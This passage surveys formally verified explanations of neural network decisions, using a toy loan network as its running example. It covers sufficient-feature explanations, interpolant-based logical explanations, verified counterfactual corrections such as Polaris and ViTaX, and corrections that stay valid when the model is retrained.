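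All these searches run many similar queries about one network, and verifiers normally start each query from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) modifies Marabou to record which combinations of on and off units it has ruled out. Those combinations stay ruled out in any later query whose region lies inside the earlier one, as happens when a batch fails and the next query frees only half of it. In tests on three tasks, including the search for minimal explanations, Marabou ran up to 1.9 times as fast.

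### Explaining a smaller network first

Another way to save time is to run the checks on a smaller network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges hidden units that behave similarly within the region and bounds the error this causes. The resulting abstract network outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's output. If the lowest value for the predicted class is at least as high as the highest value for every other class, the original network must give the same decision. Any explanation that is sufficient for the abstract network is therefore sufficient for the original.

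The reverse doesn't hold, because merging loses detail. Suppose we simplify the loan network by assuming only that its first unit contributes between 0 and 1. The score is then at least max(0, credit − 0.5) − 0.3. This bound proves that A's credit of 0.9 guarantees the loan, but it can't prove that A's income and debt do, because with credit at 0 the simplified network allows a score of −0.3.

When a check fails on the abstract network, the method runs the counterexample through the original. If the original network also changes its decision, the feature has to stay. If it doesn't, the failure came from the simplification, so the method splits some of the merged units and checks again. In the loan example, an applicant with A's income and debt but credit of 0 scores 0.4 on the original network, so the decision doesn't change and the counterexample was false. Restoring the first unit allows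 the verifier to let credit vary.

This process ends with the same minimal explanation as the plain loop would find on the original network. The researchers compared the two on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They also stopped both methods at a time limit and recorded the explanations reached by then:

| Images | Full time, original network | Full time, abstract networks | Time limit | Features kept at limit, original | Features kept at limit, abstract |
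|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

Stopping a run early still gives a sufficient explanation, though it may contain features that a longer run would drop. Even with these speedups, explaining the decision for one traffic sign image took nearly three hours.

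Anchors took about a second or less per image in the same experiments, but verification showed that its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the MNIST images, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images. For SIS, which also relies on sampling, the figures were 22%, 6% and 0%.

### Freeing many features at once

Boumazouza and colleagues point out a circularity in methods that process features in order. Choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their method, FAME, mostly avoids needing an order by freeing whole batches of features at once.

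Checking every feature separately, in parallel, and freeing all those that pass can go wrong, because features that can't flip the decision individually may flip it together. For applicant A, income, debt and credit each pass, since the other two are enough to guarantee the loan, but freeing all three removes that guarantee. However, if a feature can flip the decision while everything else stays fixed, it belongs to every sufficient explanation, so any number of such features can be added to the explanation at once.

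FAME avoids the problem by adding up the effects of the free features. It uses linear relaxation to find, for each rival class i, weights W and a constant w such that

fᵢ(x′) − f_c(x′) ≤ W · x′ + w for every x′ in the region.

Here fᵢ and f_c are the network's outputs for the rival class and the predicted class. As long as the right-hand side stays at or below zero, the rival's output can't exceed the predicted class's. The margin is how far the right-hand side is below zero at the original input, so a value of −5 gives a margin of 5. Each free feature can reduce this margin. Because the bound is linear, the largest possible reduction is the size of the feature's weight times the distance the feature can move in the direction that raises the bound. If, for every rival class, the largest reductions from a batch of features add up to no more than the margin, the whole batch can be free. Boumazouza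 and colleagues call this test a batch certificate.

If each feature in the loan network can move by at most 0.3, both hidden units stay on, so the score is exactly income − debt + credit − 0.8. A's score is 0.8, which is also its margin, and moving one feature can lower it by at most 0.3. Each feature would therefore pass a separate check, but moving all three can lower the score by 0.9, which is more than the margin. Moving any two lowers it by at most 0.6, so the certificate frees two features and keeps one fixed.

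Choosing the largest batch that fits is a knapsack problem, with the margins as capacities and the features as items. With only two classes there is one margin, and the best choice is to take the features that use the least of it until no more fit. With more classes, each feature uses some of several margins at once, and finding the best batch becomes hard. FAME therefore works greedily. For each feature, it calculates the largest share of any margin that the feature would use, then takes the feature with the lowest such share. In one round on four networks, the greedy batches were on average within about nine features of the best possible, and FAME found them roughly ten times as fast as an exact solver.

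The bounds depend on the region and can be very loose when every feature is free to change. FAME therefore computes them for a smaller region where at most m features can change at once. If all three of A's features can take any value from 0 to 1, income − debt ranges from −1 to 1. If only one can change at a time, it ranges from −0.2 to 0.9, and the narrower range allows tighter lines.

FAME tries different values of m and frees the largest batch it can certify. It then computes new bounds for a region in which the freed features and at most m others can vary, and looks for another batch. When it finds no more batches, it tests the remaining features one at a time, again using only bounds.

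### How close the results are to minimal

At that point FAME's explanation is minimal only relative to the bounds. No single remaining feature passes the bound-based test, but an exact verifier might still free some. To get a truly minimal explanation, Boumazouza and colleagues pass the result to VeriX+, which checks the remaining features with Marabou. They compared the methods on four small networks that Wu and colleagues had trained for VeriX+. The fully connected ones, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, have two hidden layers of ten units each.

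| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, bounds only | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

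The explanations in the middle column are minimal only relative to the bounds. Those in the other two columns are truly minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped from the set, provided that Marabou settled every check. A truly minimal explanation can still be larger than another explanation, as {income, debt} is larger than {credit}. On the convolutional MNIST network, VeriX+ alone kept a truly minimal set of 160 features, while FAME's bounds found a different set of 122. The exact stage then removed about nine of those 122. On the convolutional GTSRB network, the exact stage ran for another two minutes and removed none.

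FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, but its explanations weren't always smaller. On the fully connected GTSRB network, it kept 333 features, while VeriX+ kept 313. A single round of FAME kept only 243 features on that network, which is odd because further rounds should only free more features.

It is also uncertain whether FAME finds smaller explanations than VeriX+ on MNIST. Wu and colleagues had reported that VeriX+ averaged 101 pixels in 42.0 seconds on the same convolutional network with the same 5% perturbation, while Boumazouza and colleagues measured 160 pixels for VeriX+. On the fully connected network, the two teams' figures were 180 and 280. By Wu and colleagues' figures, VeriX+ finds smaller explanations than FAME on both networks. FAME's gain in speed is better supported, although the two teams used different computers.

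Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on ResNet-2B, a residual network for CIFAR-10 with five convolutional layers and two linear ones. In a residual network, some layers add their input back to their output. Each image has 1,024 pixels, and each free pixel could change by 2/255 of its range. VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round of FAME freed only 5.5 pixels on average because the bounds for the full region were loose. Repeating the process on the smaller regions freed 476 pixels, or 46% of the image, in about 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor.

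However, they report an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure. The last step can only free more pixels, so the average should not have fallen. The two averages may cover different images, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either way, the explanation keeps more than half of the image on average. Nobody knows how many of those pixels a truly minimal explanation would drop, because no exact method they tried could finish on this network.

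## Can an explanation state relations between inputs?

A sufficient explanation either fixes a feature at its exact value or leaves it free. The set {income, debt} explains applicant A's approval, but the guarantee covers only applicants with an income of exactly 0.9 and a debt of exactly 0.2. The network uses only the difference between the two, and approves any applicant whose income exceeds their debt by more than 0.3. If the three features vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, 24.5% of applicants meet this condition.

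Giving each feature a range instead of a value recovers some of this. "Income of at least 0.65 and debt below 0.35" also guarantees approval, and no pair of ranges that guarantees approval covers more applicants. It still covers only 12.25%, half as many, because separate ranges form a rectangle and the network's boundary is a sloping line.

Kolárik and colleagues define a logical explanation as any satisfiable formula over the inputs that implies the decision. The formula must be satisfiable because one that no input meets would imply every decision. A sufficient explanation is the special case in which the formula is a list of equations such as credit = 0.9. Other logical explanations can contain inequalities over several features at once, joined by "and" or "or".

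### Turning a proof into a condition

Craig interpolation, named after a theorem that William Craig published in 1957, extracts such a formula from a proof. It starts with two sets of constraints that can't both hold:

- **Input:** income = 0.9, debt = 0.2, credit = 0.9
- **Network:** the loan network, the range of each feature, and score ≤ 0

An interpolant is a formula that follows from the input constraints, contradicts the network constraints, and uses only variables that occur in both. For the loan network, the shared variables are the three features, so the interpolant can't include hidden units or the score. It covers A because it follows from A's values. It guarantees the loan because no applicant who meets it can score 0 or less.

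The proof for A is short. Since max(0, z) is never less than z,

score ≥ (income − debt) + (credit − 0.5) − 0.3 = income − debt + credit − 0.8.

If the score is 0 or less, income − debt + credit is at most 0.8. But A's values make it 1.6, which is a contradiction. The solver can derive an interpolant from either side of the contradiction. The input side gives income − debt + credit ≥ 1.6, which covers about 1% of applicants. Negating the network side gives income − debt + credit > 0.8, which covers 28%. Logicians call the first, more restrictive condition strong and the second weak. Any threshold between the two also works.

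An unsatisfiable core is a simpler way to generalise from the same contradiction. The solver deletes input constraints until the contradiction depends on every one that remains. For A, this gives one of the two minimal sufficient explanations again. A core contains only original constraints, whereas an interpolant can combine them into new ones.

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, compared these kinds of explanation on a network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features, with one hidden layer of 50 units. The averages per patient were:

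| Explanation | Features free to vary | Constraints in the formula | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolant | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Interpolation needs only one call, and that call is easy because every feature has a known value. However, the interpolants weren't strictly more general than the ranges, because the two regions typically overlapped without either containing the other.

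When the researchers enlarged MNIST images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, the time to compute an interpolant changed little, while VeriX became much slower because it makes one query per pixel. Increasing the number of hidden layers from one to four slowed interpolation more than it slowed VeriX, probably because interpolation uses a general-purpose solver with no special treatment for neural networks.

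### Fixing hidden units

Kolárik and colleagues addressed the problem of depth in 2026 by giving the solver the input's activation pattern. Their method can fix a hidden unit, which means replacing its maximum with the branch the input uses. Both of A's units are on, so fixing them turns the network into the single formula income − debt + credit − 0.8, and the solver has no cases left to split.

A proof about this simplified network applies to the original only where the same units are on. The method therefore adds their phases to the explanation:

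income > debt, credit > 0.5, and income − debt + credit > 0.8.

Both networks give the same score to every applicant with income above debt and credit above 0.5, so the last inequality guarantees that the original network also approves the loan. The general proof of correctness uses the same argument.

For applicant A, the added phases are unnecessary because the last inequality is enough by itself, and they reduce the share of applicants covered from 28% to 21%. They are essential for applicant B, whose second unit is off. B's explanation is income > debt, credit ≤ 0.5 and income − debt ≤ 0.3. Without the condition on credit, the explanation would be false, because B would get the loan if B's credit were 0.9.

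Fixing every unit's phase restricts the explanation to the linear region containing the input. A less restrictive option is to keep both branches of each maximum in the formula and guide the solver to try the input's phase first, layer by layer. Poor guidance can slow the solver but can't make the explanation wrong.

The hybrid option fixes most units and leaves free those that seem to matter for the decision. To find them, it uses gradient descent to compute an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the network puts in another class. Each step moves the input in a direction that weakens the current class while keeping it close to the original. The method then fixes every unit except those that are on for one of the two inputs and off for the other. Suppose the search for A ends at income 0.6, debt 0.5 and credit 0.6. This applicant scores −0.1, but both units are still on, so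 the hybrid option would fix both.

Kolárik and colleagues tested these methods on fully connected networks with 50 units per hidden layer, explaining 100 inputs from each dataset. The networks had 1 to 14 layers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 1 to 8 for the heart-attack data and a similar dataset on obesity. Each explanation had a time limit of 5 to 15 minutes. The 2025 interpolation method never finished on networks with more than four layers. Guiding alone improved on it substantially. Fixing every unit was fastest on the medical data and GTSRB, but it ran out of time on some deeper MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, where the solver's arithmetic became the bottleneck. The hybrid option was usually best or second best.

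VeriX was much slower than the new methods on images but slightly faster than all of them on the heart-attack data. VeriX is an older method, however, and the researchers couldn't get the faster VeriX+ to run on most of their networks. They left for future work the method that starts by explaining a smaller network. With 200 units per layer, many more runs timed out, although fixing every unit still worked well on GTSRB.

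On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, every explanation from guiding alone lay inside the one from fixing all units. This is surprising because one would expect fixing units to make explanations narrower, as it does for A. The researchers suggest that interpolation can generalise the simpler constraints more easily, and that the region with the input's activation pattern is large enough not to limit the explanations. They measured this with a strong interpolation algorithm, which stays close to the input. With weaker algorithms, the explanations often overlapped without either containing the other.

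### Patterns of hidden units as explanations

An explanation can also consist entirely of conditions on hidden units. In the loan network, "both units are off" guarantees rejection, because the score is then −0.3. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) searched for such patterns in larger networks. If a pattern also specifies every unit that feeds into the ones it mentions, it describes a single convex region of inputs. A pattern over just one layer can cover many separate regions, so it can group inputs that look different but have the same effect on that layer, such as one digit in several handwriting styles.

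To find layer patterns, the researchers recorded which units were on for many inputs and trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes/no questions, to predict the class from them. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern, which a verifier then tries to prove. On one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, a pattern in the fifth of six hidden layers matched 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs, all with the advisory "clear of conflict". The verifier could prove the pattern only after the researchers extended it to 48 of the layer's 50 units, so the proven claim is narrower than the one the tree found.

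The extended pattern was still useful as an interpolant halfway through the network. To show that every input in a certain region leads to the advisory "clear of conflict", the researchers proved in two minutes that the region always produces the pattern, and in five minutes that the pattern always produces the advisory. A direct proof with the same verifier, Reluplex, took 31 minutes.

On/off patterns can't express every reason. In the loan network, no such pattern guarantees approval, because the score can be close to −0.3 even when both units are on. A rule with a threshold can guarantee it, since the applicant gets the loan whenever the second unit's output exceeds 0.3. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that learns rules with thresholds and passes them to Marabou.

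The reported proofs are modest. For an MNIST network, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but the rule was about the last layer, which has one unit per digit and so nearly gives the answer already. For a rule that predicts the digit 2 from the 32-unit layer before it, Marabou excluded six of the nine other digits and timed out on the other three. These checks also covered only the range of values that occurred in matching training images.

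The researchers then tried Prophecy on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, but did not attempt a proof. They looked for rules that predict whether CLIP would correctly tell a car from a truck, using 497 images and 263,168 activation values for each. One rule for predicting mistakes was perfect on the training images, but CLIP misclassified only 36% of the new images that matched it, compared with about a third of all the new images.

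### Bayesian interpolants

McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, replaces the proof with probabilities from the start. A Bayesian interpolant is a condition I on chosen units, usually in a hidden layer, such that

P(I | input) ≥ α and P(output | I) ≥ α,

where α is the required level of certainty. The method estimates both probabilities from a dataset and builds I out of thresholds on single units, adding one at a time until the condition is precise enough.

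McMillan set α to 0.98 for an MNIST network. For images that the network classified as a 7, about three conditions on a layer of 4,732 units were enough to predict that output with 98% precision, meaning that the network classified 98% of the images that met the conditions as a 7. A typical condition applied to only 12% of the images classified as a 7.

He then repeated the step to find pixels that predict these hidden conditions. The resulting rules used an average of 12.4 of the 784 pixels, and the rules for a 7 usually picked out the sharp corner at the upper right. Overall, the rules were right 99.6% of the time on images held back from the search. But just over half of the 1,000 rules matched none of those 40,000 images, so the precision of those rules is unknown.

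Twelve pixels is far fewer than the hundred or more in the proven explanations of MNIST decisions. The proven explanations have to hold for every image in the perturbation region, including ones that could not be handwritten, whereas McMillan's rules only have to hold for most images like those in the dataset. He also warns that the explanation is statistical rather than causal, so the units in it may merely be correlated with the output.

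### Formulas too large to read

Interpolation avoids these uncertainties, but its formulas are long. Labbaf and colleagues concluded that their raw explanations were too complicated to read. For MNIST, most of their algorithms produced 209 inequalities per image, and the weakest produced 67,000. Removing every superfluous inequality cut one set of heart-attack explanations from 51 inequalities to about four, but increased the time per patient from 0.04 to 17 seconds. On the other two datasets, the removal timed out. On deeper networks, a single explanation from Kolárik and colleagues could take up hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX.

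As one remedy, Labbaf and colleagues let only two of a patient's features vary, such as age and blood pressure, and held the other 11 at their original values. The resulting region can be drawn on an ordinary plot and closely follows the network's decision boundary, but it applies only to patients who share those 11 values.

Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, use geometry instead. Given an image, software can find in a few seconds the darkest version that the explanation still covers. This version shows how far the pixels can darken together without changing the class. It is easy to understand, but it is only one point in the region the explanation covers and doesn't show the relations that define that region. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, describe readability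 and generality as aims that often conflict.

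## What change to the input would have reversed the decision?

The loan network rejected applicant B, who has an income of 0.5, a debt of 0.4 and credit of 0.3. B needs to know which change would get the loan and how large it must be, and a correction provides both. A sufficient explanation doesn't help B. It would have to contain all three features, because a large enough change to any one of them would reverse the decision.

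### What makes a correction useful

Zhang and colleagues argue that a correction should be minimal, stable and symbolic. A minimal correction changes the input as little as possible, and only in features that the person can change. In their example, a rejected applicant gains nothing from hearing that a 65-year-old billionaire from Nebraska would have got the loan.

A stable correction still works if the person misses the target slightly. Someone who is told that lowering their debt-to-income ratio by 10% would be enough, and lowers it by 11%, expects to get the mortgage. But a network can approve one input and reject all the inputs close to it, so stability has to be checked.

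A symbolic correction describes a set of changes, such as setting the debt-to-income ratio to any value between 20% and 30%. It can also show how that range depends on another feature.

Let v be the rejected input. A correction is a list of changes δ such that the network approves v + δ, and its size is the sum of the absolute changes. It is stable with radius e if the network also approves v + δ′ for every δ′ within distance e of δ. A symbolic correction is a connected set of corrections, described by linear inequalities. It is stable if it contains some δ and every δ′ within distance e of that δ. Its distance from the input is the size of the smallest such δ. The goal is to find the stable symbolic correction with the smallest distance.

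### Growing a region of corrections

Zhang and colleagues' tool, Polaris, starts from one correction and expands it. Suppose B can change debt and credit but not income. Polaris finds which of the two affects the score more, moves it a small step in the helpful direction, and repeats until the decision changes. B's second unit is off, so only debt affects the score, and Polaris lowers it from 0.4 to just under 0.2.

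Polaris then describes all the approved inputs in the same linear region with linear inequalities, here debt < 0.2 and credit ≤ 0.5. These inputs form the first verified region.

Next, Polaris looks for neighbouring regions by switching one unit at a time. A linear program checks whether any approved input lies exactly on the boundary where that unit switches. If one does, there are approved inputs on both sides, because the score has no jumps. The second unit switches at credit of 0.5, and the network approves any applicant on that line with debt below 0.2, so Polaris crosses it. From the new region it can also cross the line where debt is 0.5 and the first unit switches off, because the network approves applicants there if their credit is above 0.8. The search ends with three regions:

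| First unit | Second unit | B gets the loan if | Share of all debt and credit combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | debt < 0.2, with credit up to 0.5 | 10% |
| on | on | credit − debt > 0.3, with credit above 0.5 and debt below 0.5 | 20.5% |
| off | on | credit > 0.8, with debt of at least 0.5 | 10% |

Together, the verified regions form an irregular shape with seven corners. In the last step, Polaris places a small random triangle or box inside one of the regions and keeps moving its corners or sides as long as it stays within the verified regions and its area grows. The largest triangle that fits is the area where credit exceeds debt by more than 0.3, which covers 24.5% of all combinations. Two boxes tie for the largest at 20% each, one with debt below 0.2 and any credit, the other with credit above 0.8 and any debt.

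The largest shape is not always the nearest. B can reach the first box with a debt reduction of just over 0.2, but needs changes totaling more than 0.4 to reach the triangle. A stability radius of 0.05 increases these distances to just over 0.25 for the box and 0.45 for the triangle.

Polaris repeats the whole procedure for different choices of features and returns the nearest result. Every correction it returns is verified and stable, but a nearer one may exist. If Polaris fails to return a correction, one may still exist, because the first step may have missed it or the shape may have been too narrow to count as stable.

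### What Polaris found

Zhang and colleagues tested Polaris on 100 rejected inputs from each of three networks. One network accepted or rejected mortgage applications, one predicted whether a theorem-proving program would solve a problem efficiently, and one checked whether a sketch matched a standard drawing of a cat.

| Network | Hidden units | Features | Corrections found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
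| Mortgages | 1,000 | 21 | 85 | about 20 minutes |
| Theorem proving | 800 | 51 | 81 | about 2 minutes |
| Cat drawings | 4,096 | 512 | 75 | about 13 minutes |

For the first two networks, Polaris changed two features at a time, chosen from five that a user could plausibly alter. For the drawings, a second network suggested where to add lines, because there were far too many combinations to try.

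The mortgage corrections varied widely in size. One applicant only had to lower the ratio of the loan to the property's value by 0.0076. The largest correction was to raise the applicant's credit score by 100 points for most types of property. The average correction was equivalent in size to lowering the debt-to-income ratio by 19.5 percentage points, which would be hard for most borrowers.

Polaris spent most of its time setting up linear programs, which took about 60 milliseconds each, compared with one millisecond to solve them. It stopped after 100 regions. Raising this limit to 2,000 for one applicant increased the area of the correction almost ninefold, but increased the time from 2 to 28 minutes.

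A correct explanation can describe a poor model. The mortgage network caught 90% of defaults, but its precision was only 6%, so about 94 of every 100 applicants it rejected would have repaid. One correction that Zhang and colleagues examined tended towards a higher interest rate. They suggest this is because the network learned from loans made at very low rates around the 2007–2009 mortgage crisis, many of which later defaulted. Polaris can prove that the network approves the applicant at a higher rate, but not that a higher rate makes a borrower less likely to default.

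### Advice as a program

A correction specifies an input that would reverse the decision, but not the actions a person could take to get there. *Synthesizing Action Sequences for Modifying Model Decisions* (Ramakrishnan, Lee and Albarghouthi, 2019) represents those actions as a short program for the person to carry out. A domain expert lists the available actions. Each has a cost and a precondition, and many have an adjustable amount. For example, an applicant can find a guarantor only if they don't have one, and getting a degree also makes them older. The task is to find the sequence with the lowest total cost that ends in approval and meets each action's precondition when that action is taken.

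Suppose B can pay off debt at a cost equal to the amount paid, or take out a special credit card that costs 0.05 and raises credit by 0.3. The card requires debt below 0.35. Paying off debt alone costs just over 0.2. Paying off just over 0.1 and then taking the card costs just over 0.15 in total, and leaves B with debt just under 0.3 and credit of 0.6. B must pay off some debt first, because B doesn't qualify for the card at the start.

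The search starts with the empty sequence and repeatedly extends a sequence by one action. For each candidate, an optimiser adjusts the amounts to minimise

c · max(0, g₀ − g₁) + the total cost + penalties for violated preconditions,

where g₀ and g₁ are the network's outputs for rejection and approval, and c sets how much weight the decision gets. The first term is zero once the network no longer prefers rejection. Trying all short sequences first was often quickest when one or two actions were enough. For longer sequences, it was better to let the gradient or the value of this formula guide the search.

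Using sequences of up to four actions, the method solved all 100 cases for a German credit dataset, 90 of 100 for a network that predicts income, and 62 of 100 for the mortgage network from the Polaris experiments. One mortgage sequence raised the credit score by 17 points, shortened the loan by 43 months and increased the interest rate by 0.621. Polaris solved 85 of 100 cases on the same network, but the two tests used different applicants and allowed different changes.

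The method works for any differentiable model and allows complicated cost functions, but it gives up the guarantees that the sequence has the lowest cost and that the search will find one if it exists. It also doesn't verify a region around the result, so a person who follows the advice only approximately may be rejected. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this by changing the amounts at random. For the income network, only half of the sequences still worked at least 80% of the time when the amounts could be off by 3%. Most sequences for the other two networks were much less sensitive.

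### Ruling out one particular mistake

With more than two classes, some reversals matter more than others. For a self-driving car, mistaking a stop sign for a "no passing" sign is less dangerous than mistaking it for a 60 km/h speed limit. The nearest correction may lead to the less dangerous class and give no information about the more dangerous one.

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, let the user name the alternative class. Their tool, ViTaX, produces an "even if" explanation: even if these features change by up to ε, the network will not prefer the named class. More exactly, for the current class y and the named class t, it proves that

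the lowest possible output for y > the highest possible output for t

over all such changes, with every other feature fixed.

ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly each affects the output for t, then looks for the longest run from the top of the ranking that passes the test. If a run fails, every longer run fails too, so ViTaX can use binary search, which takes about ten checks for an image with 784 pixels.

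On a traffic-sign network, ViTaX's explanations contained 31 features on average and took 47 seconds. VeriX, which has to rule out every other class, kept 765 features and took 1,536 seconds. On MNIST, ViTaX found 121 features in 12 seconds, while VeriX found 472 in 700 seconds.

The times fairly measure how long a user has to wait, but the sizes are not comparable. A smaller set from VeriX means a shorter explanation, because VeriX returns the features that must stay fixed. ViTaX returns features that are free to change, so a smaller set can also mean that the network is more fragile. For example, Applicant A's approval holds under changes of up to 0.3 to any two features, but not to all three. If the network were more robust, all three could change, and the explanation would be larger.

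The ViTaX guarantee is also narrower, because it rules out only a switch to the named class, and the network could still switch to a third one. The proof that the run is the longest possible assumes an exact solver. A different ranking could also give a different set.

### Advice or adversarial example?

Polaris finds its first correction with a modified version of a method for fooling image classifiers, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted another such method. A correction may therefore be an adversarial example that exploits a quirk of the network. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed corrections as explanations of automated decisions and noted that they rely on the same underlying techniques as adversarial examples.

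Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, made the connection exact. Near the input, they approximate the score f(x) by a linear function with weights w. The method of Wachter and colleagues and an attack called DeepFool then give the same change if both aim for the decision boundary:

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

Both methods take the shortest straight step to the boundary, whether the purpose is to help B or to deceive the bank. B's score is −0.2 and the weights on income, debt and credit are 1, −1 and 0, so ‖w‖² is 2. The step would therefore raise income by 0.1 and lower debt by 0.1.

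One reply is that adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations use different measures of distance. Wachter and colleagues observe that attacks tend to make tiny changes to many features, whereas a good explanation changes only a few. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider the two formally equivalent and distinguish them by whether the features mean something to people, as income does but a single pixel doesn't.

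*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) draws a better distinction: an adversarial example has to be misclassified, but a correction doesn't. A classifier that is always right would therefore have corrections but no adversarial examples. For instance, the correction that changes its answer from "3" to "9" would be an image that really shows a 9.

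This also explains why the same method tends to give useful corrections for loans but adversarial examples for images. Realistic images are a tiny fraction of possible pixel combinations, so the nearest input in another class probably resembles nothing in the training data, and the network is unreliable on such inputs. Loan data have fewer features with simpler relations between them, so this happens less often.

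Freiesleben's distinction is sound, but we can't apply it by looking at the network alone. Whether B's correction is adversarial depends on whether an applicant with the corrected values should get the loan, which no verifier can prove.

Researchers therefore rely on partial safeguards. Zhang and colleagues let the user set a minimum size for corrections, on the assumption that larger changes are not adversarial. This excludes imperceptible changes but not large, meaningless ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried to reverse the rejection of 16 cat drawings by adding lines, and succeeded with 11. Every added line was long enough to see, and one looked like an extra whisker, but others seemed arbitrary.

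For images, *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two remedies: keeping the altered image close to real data, or using a network that resists adversarial examples. The first remedy is only partial. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that one method for finding realistic corrections has the same objective as an attack that searches for realistic adversarial examples, if both use the same model of the data and may change every feature.

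### Corrections that survive a change of model

Another objection is that the network may change before the person returns. If B lowers debt to 0.19, the score is 0.01 and the current network approves the application. A retrained network that subtracts 0.32 instead of 0.3 would reject B again. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, warn that a mortgage provider could be liable for such contradictory statements. Minimal corrections are especially vulnerable to retraining because they lie close to the decision boundary.

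Jiang and colleagues replace each weight with an interval and use mixed-integer programming to bound the network's output on the corrected input. If even the lowest possible output means approval, the correction is valid for every network whose weights lie in those intervals. Suppose the loan network's weights on income and debt, and the constant 0.3, can each change by up to 0.05. If B changes only debt, the lowest possible score is

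0.95 × 0.5 − 1.05 × debt − 0.35 = 0.125 − 1.05 × debt.

This is positive only if debt is below about 0.119, so B would have to pay off 0.28 instead of 0.2 to be certain of approval.

This test can be too strict. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) points out that the intervals also include networks that would change the decision on the original input. If a new network approves B without any correction, it doesn't matter whether that network would approve the corrected version.

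Work from 2025 and 2026 provides guarantees for other kinds of change:

- **A limited total change to the weights.** Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change*, find the correction with the best balance between effort and validity under the worst such change. If the changes to all weights can add up to at most a fixed amount, the worst case puts the whole amount on one weight. The algorithm therefore solves two simple problems per feature and keeps the best answer. The proof covers only generalized linear models, such as logistic regression. For a neural network, the algorithm uses a local linear approximation, so the guarantee no longer holds.
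- **Other models that fit the data almost as well.** Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, approximate the set of these models by an ellipsoid around the trained weights θ. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to an input x is θ·x − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x), where ε is the permitted loss of fit and H measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. For a neural network, only the last layer can vary.
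- **An update with new data.** Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, use a probability distribution over the weights. If the old model gives approval a probability of at least 1 − δ, the updated one gives it at least 1 − δ − 2√(D/2), where D measures how far the distribution has moved. In one example, adding 1% more data gave a bound of 0.972, and the actual probability was 0.998. But D is known only after the update. For a correction that starts at 0.95, the bound falls below one half once D exceeds about 0.1.

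These guarantees are hard to compare because each assumes a different change to the network. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested eight methods against the same changed networks. They trained small networks with two layers of 32 units on four datasets, then altered them in eight ways, including randomly changing the weights, retraining on resampled data, and using a different architecture. The table shows how many corrections survived, averaged over the eight kinds of change. Distance is the average change per input feature, relative to how much that feature typically varies.

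| Method | Guarantee | Survived, breast cancer data | Survived, home-equity credit data | Distance, credit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | none | 67.8% | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| Nearest accepted example | none | 94.8% | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | probable validity under small random weight changes | 58.5% | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | probable validity across a chosen family of retrained networks | 97.0% | 97.8% | 0.92 |
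| RNCE | certain validity under small weight changes | 98.5% | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced setting | none | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.96 |

RobX did best, although it has no formal guarantee. It moves a correction towards accepted training examples until the network's output hardly varies nearby. RNCE, from Jiang and colleagues, also did well, but its certificate doesn't explain why, because it only covers changes of up to 0.005 to each weight and retraining can change the weights much more. Kostrzewa and Zięba note that a different retraining procedure could invalidate many of RNCE's corrections without contradicting the proof.

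APΔS shows how narrow such a guarantee can be. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its corrections still worked after small random changes to the weights, but only 11% did after the network was retrained from a new random starting point. On average across the four datasets, the small changes altered 0.95% of the networks' predictions, while retraining altered 4.57%.

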